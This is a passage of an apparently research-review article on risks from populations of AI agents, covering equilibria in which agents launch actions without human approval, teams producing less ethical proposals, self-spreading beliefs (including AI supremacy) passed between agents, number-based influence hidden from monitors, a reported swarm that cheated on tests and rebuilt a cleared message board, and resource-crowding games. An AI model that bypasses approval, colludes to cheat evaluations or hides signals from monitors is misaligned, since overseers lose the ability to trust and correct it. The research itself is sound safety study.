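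This pair fails because, unless the agents randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking. If the second agent waits, the first expects a higher payoff from launching (0.41) than from waiting (0.39). Once the first launches, the second also expects more from launching (0.10) than from waiting (0.03). Yet each would expect a higher payoff if both waited.

The cause is what a launch adds when the other campaign is already running. For the first agent, that is (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂, or 0.4(u₁ − u₂). If the two campaigns are independent, this has a mean of 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384 and a variance of 0.16 × 2 = 0.32, so the agent would wait only if the mean were 0.16 or less. Sharing the budget cuts the expected gain by a fifth but the variance by two-thirds. With less at stake, the manager's choice is closer to random, and an agent that waits risks having the manager run only the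 campaign it distrusts. This can happen even when neither agent is close to overconfidence. With means of m and −m, each agent alone is corrigible for m up to 0.5, but both launching is an equilibrium for any m above 0.3.

None of this happens if payoffs add up, so that the two campaigns together earn u₁ + u₂. The other agent's choice then adds the same amount to each of an agent's options, so an agent that prefers to wait still does. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds for any number of agents. But a small departure from addition can be enough to change that preference. If running both campaigns brings in an extra 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 expects its launch to add 0.55 when the other campaign is running, which is over the limit of 0.5, so it launches without asking.

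The proof shows that such failures are possible, not that language models commit them. It assumes that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and do not revise their own. The overseer must also be fallible, because a manager who always picked the best available option could only benefit from having more options. The result also depends on the agents disagreeing, because if both expected the campaigns to do equally well, each would rather wait even when the other launched. Copies of one model should often agree when they see the same evidence, but instructions to promote different campaigns could make their estimates differ. The agents must also be able to launch without permission, which an operator can often prevent in software.

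Agrawal and colleagues expect more trouble when agents have different principals. An earlier version of their paper illustrates this with two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat, though the example is not a case of their formal model. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Let p be the chance that the other system waits. Waiting then gives an expected 6p + 2(1 − p) and acting gives 4p + 3(1 − p), so waiting is better only if p is above 1/3. Two systems that trust each other would both wait, but a developer who prepares its system for the worst could push both into acting.

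### Teams compared with single agents

Experimental evidence suggests that something similar happens to ethical behaviour. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal, and the researchers based each task on conduct that a US federal agency had alleged to be unlawful. In one, a regional bank wanted to grow its market presence and profits, as Countrywide Financial had done through discriminatory lending that led to a $335 million settlement. In the team version, agents played the consultancy's managers, specialists and interns, emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles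 and asked it to simulate the discussion before writing.

The other two tasks were for a software team. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In both, the program that scored best on the business goal would do harm.

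A language model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics, using an ethics rubric adapted from Claude's constitution. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics, partly because they refused more often and refusals were given a perfect score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For a proposal to increase a social network's users, single agents averaged 6.53 for ethics and teams 3.41. Human raters also scored the teams lower. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, a smaller gap than the model's 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were crowdworkers, not ethicists, but their agreement with the model makes it unlikely that it was just rewarding cautious language.

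The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers divided the work, and agents with a narrow job, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics, while agents with broader roles did raise concerns. Second, the team failed to act on those concerns. Agents ignored emails objecting to the plan and stopped writing to the agents that sent them. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced system itself but approved the proposal. Adding reviewers alone did not close the gap.

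Hierarchy and who could email whom had only small effects across 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents. The choice of model mattered much more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the newer model improved single agents and teams equally.

Shen and colleagues found no general gap in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini, but this is weak evidence that teams of those models are safe. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. For anyone deploying newer models, the news task is the most useful result because it shows that a model can become safer without its teams becoming as safe. In the main comparisons,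 the agents shared one overall goal and differed only in their jobs. In some further consultancies, proposals were less ethical when the researchers told a larger share of the agents to ignore ethics. Even those teams worked on one proposal for one client, so the study can't show what happens when agents have separate objectives.

### Correlated failure

Adding more agents to check one another's work helps much less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, all five will miss 0.001% of errors (0.1⁵), but if they always miss the same errors, that figure rises to 10%.

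Even a little correlation makes it much more likely that all the checkers miss the same error. Suppose five checkers each miss 10% of errors, and that they act as one checker in 1% of cases and independently in the rest. All five then miss an error in 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.001% of cases, or about 0.1%, which is about a hundred times the rate under full independence. Adding 45 more checkers with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared failures alone account for 0.1%.

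The same arithmetic applies to misconduct. If 1,200 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day, an average of 1.2 misbehave per day, whether or not their failures are correlated. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than ten agents misbehave on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they are perfectly correlated, no agent misbehaves on most days, but all 1,200 misbehave at once about every three years. Tests of a single agent can estimate its 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving, but they can't show which of these two populations it belongs to.

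Anderson concludes more broadly that evidence against stable hidden goals in today's models is not enough to show that a large population is safe. Many accounts of catastrophic risk concern an AI that secretly pursues the same bad goal wherever it runs, but a model without such a goal may still behave badly in particular situations, for example when a task seems impossible without cheating. If thousands of copies are in that situation, they may all misbehave at about the same time without any plan to do so. Anderson considers these correlated failures less dangerous than deliberate coordination between scheming agents, but thinks that developers underestimate them. They are also a reason to use a different model as a monitor.

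### How bad behaviour could spread

Anderson describes two ways many agents could go wrong together. In one, agents pass an idea or habit to one another. In the other, something in a shared environment, such as a code repository or a popular website, affects every agent that reads it.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested the first route with ideas that encourage agents to pass them on. They had a language model rewrite candidate messages repeatedly and kept those that spread best. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each, and one had instructions to spread a belief. The beliefs included a fairly harmless passion for whales and the harmful view that AI systems should dominate humans.

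The harmful beliefs generally spread less well. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up the cause of whales and began writing whale-translation software, but resisted AI supremacy. Gemini 3 Flash agents adopted both. Some converted Gemini agents dropped their tasks, wrote the slogans into shared files and discussed "purging" agents that had not joined. An idea in shared files can keep spreading by the environmental route, even to agents that never received a message about it.

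In the second setting, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in files. When an idea came with an instruction to carry out some action, agents passed it on in 55% of meetings if they had saved it in a file that automatically became part of their instructions, and in 17% if they had saved it elsewhere. As a rough guide, an idea that is passed on with probability p keeps spreading if each agent carrying it meets more than 1/p new agents, which is about two in the first case and six in the second.

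More capable models were not always more resistant to self-spreading ideas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents without a task or a defined role were easier to persuade. A one-paragraph warning about such ideas protected agents almost completely, and some warned agents talked the other agent out of the idea. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, their usual method produced nothing that spread. They also found no evidence that any such idea had spread very successfully on the real site, and concluded that the risk is "real but currently limited".

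A warning can help agents recognise an idea only if the idea is visible. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studied a hidden form of influence, in which a model associates an apparently meaningless number with something unrelated. For example, telling a small Qwen model to favour the number 613 made it more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers gave such an instruction to the first of six agents in a chain and let each agent talk to the next. They discarded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

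The preference weakened at each step but often survived. Compared with random numbers, numbers linked to lions made the first agent about 20 times as likely to choose a lion, on average, and the sixth about twice as likely. Effects on honesty were much smaller. In a chain of three agents, accuracy on a test of common misconceptions was higher with numbers that made the model more truthful than with numbers that made it less so, by 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. An open instruction to behave badly lowered accuracy by about 15 points, from 78.7% to 63.4%.

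The finding matters for copies because these associations are specific to each model. Many agents in a mixed population could repeat the number without acquiring the preference. But agents that share one set of weights all have the association, and the messages available to a monitor mention only a number. Weckbecker and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the strength of the effect in much larger models is unclear.

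Bad behaviour may also spread without anyone trying to spread it. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents drifted towards anti-social behaviour by interacting in social dilemmas. Repeating their original instructions often made the drift worse, so a warning that works against persuasive messages may not work here. How the agents are connected may also matter. In *Contagion Networks* (2026), three agents weakened a bias when they were connected in a chain and amplified it when each was connected to both of the others, although the experiment had only two to four runs per measurement. Good behaviour can spread too. In *Alignment Propagation*, Zheng, Hsing and colleagues trained one agent to cooperate and report that its cooperation spread to untrained agents through interaction.

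There is much less direct evidence on the environmental route, but it may be the more serious one for copies that work in one company's code, because the agents don't have to meet or persuade one another. A single misleading file could affect thousands of them in the same hour.

### Whether rogue swarms become more ambitious

A rogue swarm is a group of agents that organise themselves to pursue something their principals do not want. Anderson, loosely following a post by Hu and Mallen, argues that such swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument has three steps, which Anderson calls formation, drift and selection.

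Formation depends on which agents look for help. Agents with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, because such goals take more computing power, skill and access than one agent has. Suppose 1% of agents have an ambitious goal and all of them seek help, while only 1% of the other agents do. About half of the agents seeking help will then be ambitious. This example assumes that agents with modest goals rarely get stuck, which is not yet the case. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, the agents mostly sought one another out after getting stuck on test questions. Anderson expects ambitious agents to make up a larger share of those seeking help as models improve and get stuck on fewer ordinary tasks.

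Drift happens inside a swarm. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, those with ambitious goals will want more influence and will try harder to convert the rest. Anderson calls this step more speculative and concedes that the incident does not support it, because the swarm kept to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to its tests. It is also unclear whether each attempt to spread a goal is more likely to succeed when the goal is ambitious.

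Papadopoulos and colleagues' results give a further reason for doubt. As some of their ideas passed through a chain of up to ten meetings, the agents kept spreading them but made them much milder. A claim that artificial minds are superior became a plan to wait until humans had set some goals, and a call for American dominance became a remark about dependence on ordinary computer hardware and Linux. These agents had mild default instructions and no stake in the original ideas, so agents under strong pressure to finish a task might behave differently.

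If monitoring or routine maintenance breaks up most swarms, selection will favor those that hide well or re-form. OpenAI once cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. Anderson adds that accounts of such incidents will enter later models' training data, which could reinforce the tendency to form swarms, though a single case would probably not do so by much.

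Selection is a good reason to expect swarms to be persistent and secretive, but Anderson's inference from persistence to ambition is weaker. The agents that rebuilt the message board were persistent, yet they still sought only the answers to their tests. It is also unclear how much the swarm changed its members. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so many that joined may have needed little persuasion.

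## Experiments with shared resources

Researchers study how agents treat a shared resource by having them play social dilemma games in which each agent has its own payoff. Most of these games have a known best result, so researchers can measure how far the agents fall short of it.

### Groups of 4 and groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used three games of 20 rounds each. In each round, every player either cooperates or defects. Players see how many others cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones, and they cannot talk.

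- Public goods: cooperators each put one unit into a pot, which doubles and pays out equally to everyone. Each player earns 2 per round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
- Collective risk: everyone receives 2 if at least half the group gives up one unit to prevent a disaster. The best result is for exactly half to contribute.
- Common pool: players harvest a stock that regrows, and a greedy player takes twice as much as a restrained one. If everyone holds back until the last round, each earns 42 units over the game. If everyone is greedy in the first round, each earns 4 and the stock never recovers.

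Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each described strategies in words and then turned them into code. The researchers collected 9,216 strategies, asking for a collective attitude in half of them and a selfish one in the other half. These programs then played the games, which made large groups practical but meant that the models couldn't revise a strategy partway through a game.

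The table shows how often the collective strategies cooperated, then how often the selfish ones did. The rates are averages over every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a short four-player game, including many that would rarely occur, so they are not rates from actual play.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
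| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

When strategies from one model played each other, no model was reliably best. In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, largely because its selfish strategies often opened by cooperating. GPT's groups earned close to the minimum when most of their strategies were selfish. But in the common pool game, a group of 64 of Gemini's collective strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare.

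Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy one another's choice of model and attitude. After each set of games, a user compared payoffs with one randomly chosen peer. Users copied an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer with the largest possible payoff advantage only 73% of the time. The next table shows the population after about 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

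| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

The 23% is worse than it looks, because a group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24%.

Group size matters partly because a contributor in the public goods game recovers half of its unit in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of it in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who benefit from one another. If half the population is collective, one in 16 groups of 4 will contain only collective players, and their high earnings will attract imitators. A group of 64 will almost never contain only collective players. The simulation assumes that users know their peers' payoffs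 and switch freely, so it shows which way imitation pushes the population, but not how fast a real market would change.

### A reserve the agents could have kept

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had models make every decision live. Four copies of one model each managed an electricity user with its own battery and access to a shared reserve. They told each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone. Each agent could see its own supply and demand, and the reserve's current level, condition and expected inflow. It could not see what the others took, had no record of earlier rounds and could not communicate.

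The reserve regrows like a fish stock. With S units in a reserve that can hold K, it gains

rS(1 − S/K)

per round, where r is the rate of regrowth. The gain is largest when the reserve is half full, where it equals rK/4. Each agent needed 10 kWh a night and had a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day, so the four together were 11 kWh short. In the scarcest of the main conditions, the reserve could replace at most 9.17 kWh per round. The agents could close this gap of 1.83 kWh if each cut its use by about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its nightly demand.

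GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all kept the reserve healthy when it could replenish as much as they needed. In the scarcest condition, the agents effectively emptied it within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to take emergency electricity from the grid, at least 93% of it in the second half of the run, so the shortage affected the same agents that had drained the reserve.

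To check that a better result was possible, the researchers calculated what a social planner, a single decision-maker who counts every agent's supply equally, would do. The planner kept the reserve at or above its most productive level. The researchers also calculated what four purely self-interested agents would do. These agents preserved the reserve too if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they drained it, much as the models had. Supply ten rounds ahead counts for about 60% as much as present supply at the first rate and about 35% at the second.

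Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the failure, and the cause is unclear. The models may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve regrows or failed to coordinate. Hiding earlier rounds also made a slow decline harder to notice. The benchmarks assume fixed policies and an endless future, so the comparison doesn't measure how patient the models are.

### Contributing whatever the risk

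Agents can also waste resources by cooperating too much. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the total fell short of 120, everyone lost their remaining units with probability p. Players could see everyone's past contributions but could not send messages.

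A player who contributes nothing to a failed effort expects to keep 40(1 − p). If all six players contribute an equal share of the target, each keeps 20 for certain. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5 and by meeting the target exactly when p is above 0.5. The best possible payoff, averaged over the 11 risk levels the researchers tested, is 25.5.

| Six copies of | Paid per player at zero risk | Games that met the target | Average expected payoff |
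|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Every model except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Extreme caution could explain that, but not contributing when there was no risk, as four of the five did. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups met the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Some contributions were also wasted, which the success rates don't show. Grok's groups always met the target but kept contributing long after they had reached it. Qwen's players usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so they gave nearly enough and still missed the target.

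Several models could identify which choice earned more at each level of risk, but this barely affected how much they contributed. Telling models that only their own final payoff mattered had more effect. At zero risk, this instruction cut Claude's average contribution to 0.3 and Gemini's to 1.4, while Grok's was still 36.7. With this instruction and a risk above zero, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little when the risk was low and its full share when the risk was high.

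An exact equal share proved fragile when models were mixed. Six copies of Gemini always met the target, but when Qwen replaced one copy, the group met it in only 11 of 30 games. The games between copies of Gemini would, on their own, have made it look like a dependable partner.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, and found that a larger population could help. This doesn't contradict Willis and colleagues, because the groups always had six players, however large the population was. Within one group, whoever contributes less always earns more, so imitation favoured Qwen when the population was a single group of six. In a population of 30, players also compared themselves with members of other groups, and imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. The two studies suggest that the number of agents sharing one resource matters more than the total number of agents. An operator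 might therefore do better to give small groups their own quotas than to let thousands of agents draw on one pool.

### Crowding onto limited capacity

Restraint by every agent doesn't help if it leaves capacity unused. Some agents need to use the resource while others wait, which is hard for agents that reason alike.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource with capacity for one or two. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, saw how many had made requests in recent rounds, and could not talk to each other. An agent scored a point for requesting when there was room or for staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. By taking turns, the agents could have used all the capacity without overloading the resource.

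If four agents sharing two units each tossed a coin to decide whether to request one, they would overload the system in 31.25% of rounds. Smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. This is weak evidence that greater capability makes overload more likely, because the models were mostly old and the runs differed in more than model size.

The "tribes" that Mori and Johnson report are weaker still as evidence of group behaviour. They gave many agents personalities, such as optimist or pessimist, and later used a statistical method to sort 154 agents into three types by how often they made requests and how often they succeeded. Agents of one type had not formed groups or recognised one another. Personality strongly influenced type, and 73% of optimists fell into the type that made the most requests. One type's average rate of involvement in overloads is also hard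 to reconcile with how often overloads occurred. When four agents share two units, every overload involves at least three of them, so a 72.5% overload rate means that the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents from the large-model runs with four players belong to a type that averaged 21%.

In a companion paper, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) created groups that agents could join and leave, but the rules for joining and leaving were part of the surrounding software. The models were tiny, with at most 410 million parameters. When the shared resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, agents that chose at random caused the fewest overloads. With more room, varied agents that learned from experience did better.

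Newer models also crowd onto the same resource. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 chose A, the ten whose jobs were not processed all switched to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, the jobs finished sooner.

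In the main test, server A had broken down and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. With one round left, the nine remaining agents each received the same record of a successful request to A. They could not communicate or see one another's choices. Eight of the nine jobs could have finished if the agents had split between A and server B. With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, so about six jobs finished while B stood idle. Agents of the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose B and finished 4.88 jobs on average.

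Choosing A made sense given the evidence but not given the other agents' choices. If eight agents choose A, a ninth has a 6/9 chance of success there and is certain to succeed at B. But if all nine reason this way, they may all switch to B and finish only two jobs. Agents that choose independently do best when each picks A about 74% of the time, which finishes 7.40 jobs on average.

### How sensible polling floods a queue

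The agents in these games could only choose from a short menu, but agents in an Anthropic experiment could write their own programs. They managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth, and those without another way to coordinate wrote background programs that submitted requests 30 times per second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Thirty programs running at that rate would reach 2.4 million requests in about 45 minutes.

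Asking repeatedly whether a machine is free is called polling, and a simple model shows why fast polling makes sense for each agent. Suppose that 30 agents share a server and that each free slot goes to whichever agent happens to ask next. An agent's share of the slots is then its share of the requests. Suppose also that the server can do 1,000 units of work per second, that answering a request takes 1 unit and that running a job takes 100. With R requests per second, it completes

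(1,000 − R)/100

jobs per second. An agent can poll slowly, once per second, or fast, 30 times per second. Its jobs per second depend on what the other 29 do:

| | The others poll slowly | The others poll fast |
|---|---|---|
| The agent polls slowly | 0.32 | 0.0015 |
| The agent polls fast | 4.8 | 0.033 |

For each agent, polling fast is about 15 times better than polling slowly if the others are slow, and 22 times better if they are fast. But if all 30 poll fast, 90% of the server's work is answering requests, and each agent completes about a tenth of what it would if all were slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma with 30 players. An agent that keeps failing to get a slot has good reason to ask more often, even if it doesn't want to harm the others or know that they exist.

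Anthropic's result is less precise than this model because the company gives neither the number of agents nor the system's normal capacity. It is therefore unclear whether the flood reduced the number of jobs or whether 117 was all the system could take. The agents' behaviour is the more useful finding, because it shows that they will build tools to compete for a resource when they have access to a computer.

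A possible remedy, based on the model, is for the server to give each job a numbered place in line, so that agents gain nothing by asking again and have no reason to poll. Limiting requests per agent would also help, as long as agents can't get around the limit by starting more agents.

### Capability, communication, sanctions and instructions

Greater capability has not reliably solved these problems. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had the models reason for longer, Gemini's average shortfall in the reserve fell from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok did not improve. In the two-server test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used more reasoning than the other models but still crowded onto server A. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) reports that better institutions can help when a group fails to build usable shared information, but lose their advantage when a stronger model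 can do the same work directly. Splitting up nine identical agents seems to be a case where institutions would help, because a better answer is no use if all nine agents give it.

Communication does not guarantee cooperation either. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Agents that followed evidential decision theory and expected the others to choose as they did would have cooperated. The actual agents may have defected because they anticipated the end of the game. Willis and colleagues found that selfish strategies almost always defected in the last round, but Anthropic does not report when its agents defected or whether they knew how long the game would last.

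In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), honest agents used messages to signal their intentions and recover from accidental defections, while deceptive agents used them as cover for taking more. Deception failed in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a victim could stop cooperating with the agent that had cheated it, but succeeded in the public goods game, where nobody can exclude a free-rider. Anthropic suggests a central forum as a possible remedy for flooded queues, but a forum that cannot exclude agents could have the same weakness.

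Sanctions are one such means. In earlier human experiments, letting players pay to fine one another raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option slightly lowered contributions among language-model agents. The agents tended to punish those who gave more, and being punished barely affected whom they punished next. This result weighs against sanctions that agents impose on one another, but not against an operator's power to cut off an agent that breaks a rule.

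The cooperation rates in Willis and colleagues' study show that prosocial instructions clearly change behaviour, but some wording can have unintended effects. The study expressed the collective attitude with the words "altruistic", "benevolent", "prosocial" and "collective". In the common pool game, "collective" produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those from the other three words, in all three models. Agents can also be too cautious. Mori and Johnson's risk-averse agents kept overloads to 25%, but the agents that made the fewest requests went without the resource for up to 73.5 rounds in a row on average.

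Instructions that differ between agents have worked better than instructions to be considerate. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number without saying what it was for. With different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol agents finished 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 6.00 without numbers. When all nine agents received the same number, they finished only 5.12, because whole groups sometimes switched to B together. Gemini agents also improved with different numbers, while Claude Haiku 5.5 agents ignored them. The Haiku agents did spread out when a rule sent those with numbers below 0.22 to B. The same rule made GPT-6 Luna agents do worse, because many of those left free to choose also went to B. An operator with a list of the waiting jobs could instead assign each one to a server.

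### From games to deployed agents

These games don't test whether an agent can notice a dilemma. Willis and colleagues' instructions named the public goods game and gave its formula, and Huynh and colleagues' standard instructions called their game a social dilemma. Both probably appear often in the models' training data. A deployed agent whose job keeps failing may get only an error message, so a high rate of cooperation in a named game is little reason to expect restraint from it.

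Most of the games also give all players equal needs, so an equal share is fair and more cooperation is usually better. On a real cluster of machines, one agent may be restoring a hospital's records while another tidies up old files, and the second should give way entirely. To do this, it would need to know which job matters more and have some reason to believe the other agent when it says its job is urgent, and a game with identical payoffs can't test for either.

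The measured rates also do not carry over easily from one setting to another. Ezaki and colleagues repeated one of their tests within October 2026 using the same prompt, and the share of GPT-6 Luna agents that chose server A without seeing the success record ranged from 27% to 52%.

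## Experiments on agreement and group judgement

Thinking alike helps a team of agents agree on a name or a file format, but it makes agents crowd onto the same server. It is also a problem when there is a right answer and only one agent has the fact that reveals it. Whether a high rate of agreement is a good result therefore depends on the experiment.

### How a convention forms

The naming game is a standard model of how groups settle on a convention, such as a shared name, when the choice itself matters little. Two agents meet at random and each picks a name from a list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran the game with 24 copies of one model and a list of ten letters. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't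 mention a larger group.

In a 2025 study in *Science Advances*, the whole group settled on one letter with each of the four models tested, and groups of up to 200 agents could do the same. When there were only two letters, an agent nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so a letter with a small lead spread to more and more agents.

Groups also came to favour certain letters when their members did not at first. Given a choice of Q or M, Llama 3.1 70B agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first meeting. By the third meeting, their choices depended on what they remembered of the earlier ones. An agent that had played M and then Q, and mismatched both times, chose M next in 85% of cases. An agent that had played Q and then M, and also mismatched both times, chose Q next in only 45%. Differences like this added up over many meetings and pushed the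 groups towards M.

The number of agents also changes the result. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each of four models was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate much larger groups. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. A test with three agents would therefore have given little warning of the result with 1,000. Some groups settled on the word their members had initially been less likely to choose. For one pair of words, Llama agents showed this reversal only in groups of six or more.

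The group's choice also depends on which agents can meet. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same recorded probabilities in networks of up to 100,000 agents. Large GPT-4o groups always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but 100,000 agents with only four contacts each always chose "he".

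### Consensus among 1,000 agents

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia started half of the agents with one of two meaningless options and half with the other. They then repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current choices and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026.

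Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, so that m is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. An agent with a β of 0 tosses a coin, and one with a high β nearly always joins the majority. A lasting majority can form only if β is above 1, and full consensus takes more than that. In a unanimous group, each agent breaks ranks with probability 1/(e^(2β) + 1), or roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore has less than one dissenter on average if

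β > ½ ln N

The researchers derived approximately the same condition for a group to reach consensus quickly. It requires a β of about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. At 3.5, an agent follows a unanimous group about 99.9% of the time. Larger groups are at a further disadvantage because β fell for most models as the list of choices grew longer.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached consensus in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The estimated limit on group size for consensus was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. The evidence is thinnest at that size, where GPT-4 Turbo's time to consensus comes from a single run. All ten models are old. The better ones generally had higher limits, so current models may well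 have higher limits still.

Large groups struggled here but became more predictable in the naming game. This may be because a player in the naming game reacts only to its last five partners, however large the group, whereas De Marzo's agents had to respond to a list of the whole group. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show only "a basic ingredient" of coordination. The agents had no work to divide, and neither option could be wrong.

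### How a minority can tip the group

To test how easily a group's convention could be changed, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used a rival name. In experiments with people, such a committed minority has needed to be about 25% of the group to win over the rest. With language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. Replacing a name that the group favoured took a larger number of committed agents. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents.

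A minority has much more influence if it is well connected. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents in a network where a few hubs had many contacts and most agents had few. The median number of committed agents needed was about 300 if they occupied the hubs, 1,600 if they were scattered at random and 3,500 if they had the fewest contacts. In a real population, an orchestrator or the author of a widely read forum post would probably have a hub's influence. Committed agents need not be attackers, since an agent whose client insists on one file format would behave the same way.

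De Marzo's 1,000-agent study did not test committed minorities, but a follow-up did. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless options with 100 pairs of real opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. Because models prefer some opinions to others, the formula gains a term h for this bias:

P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

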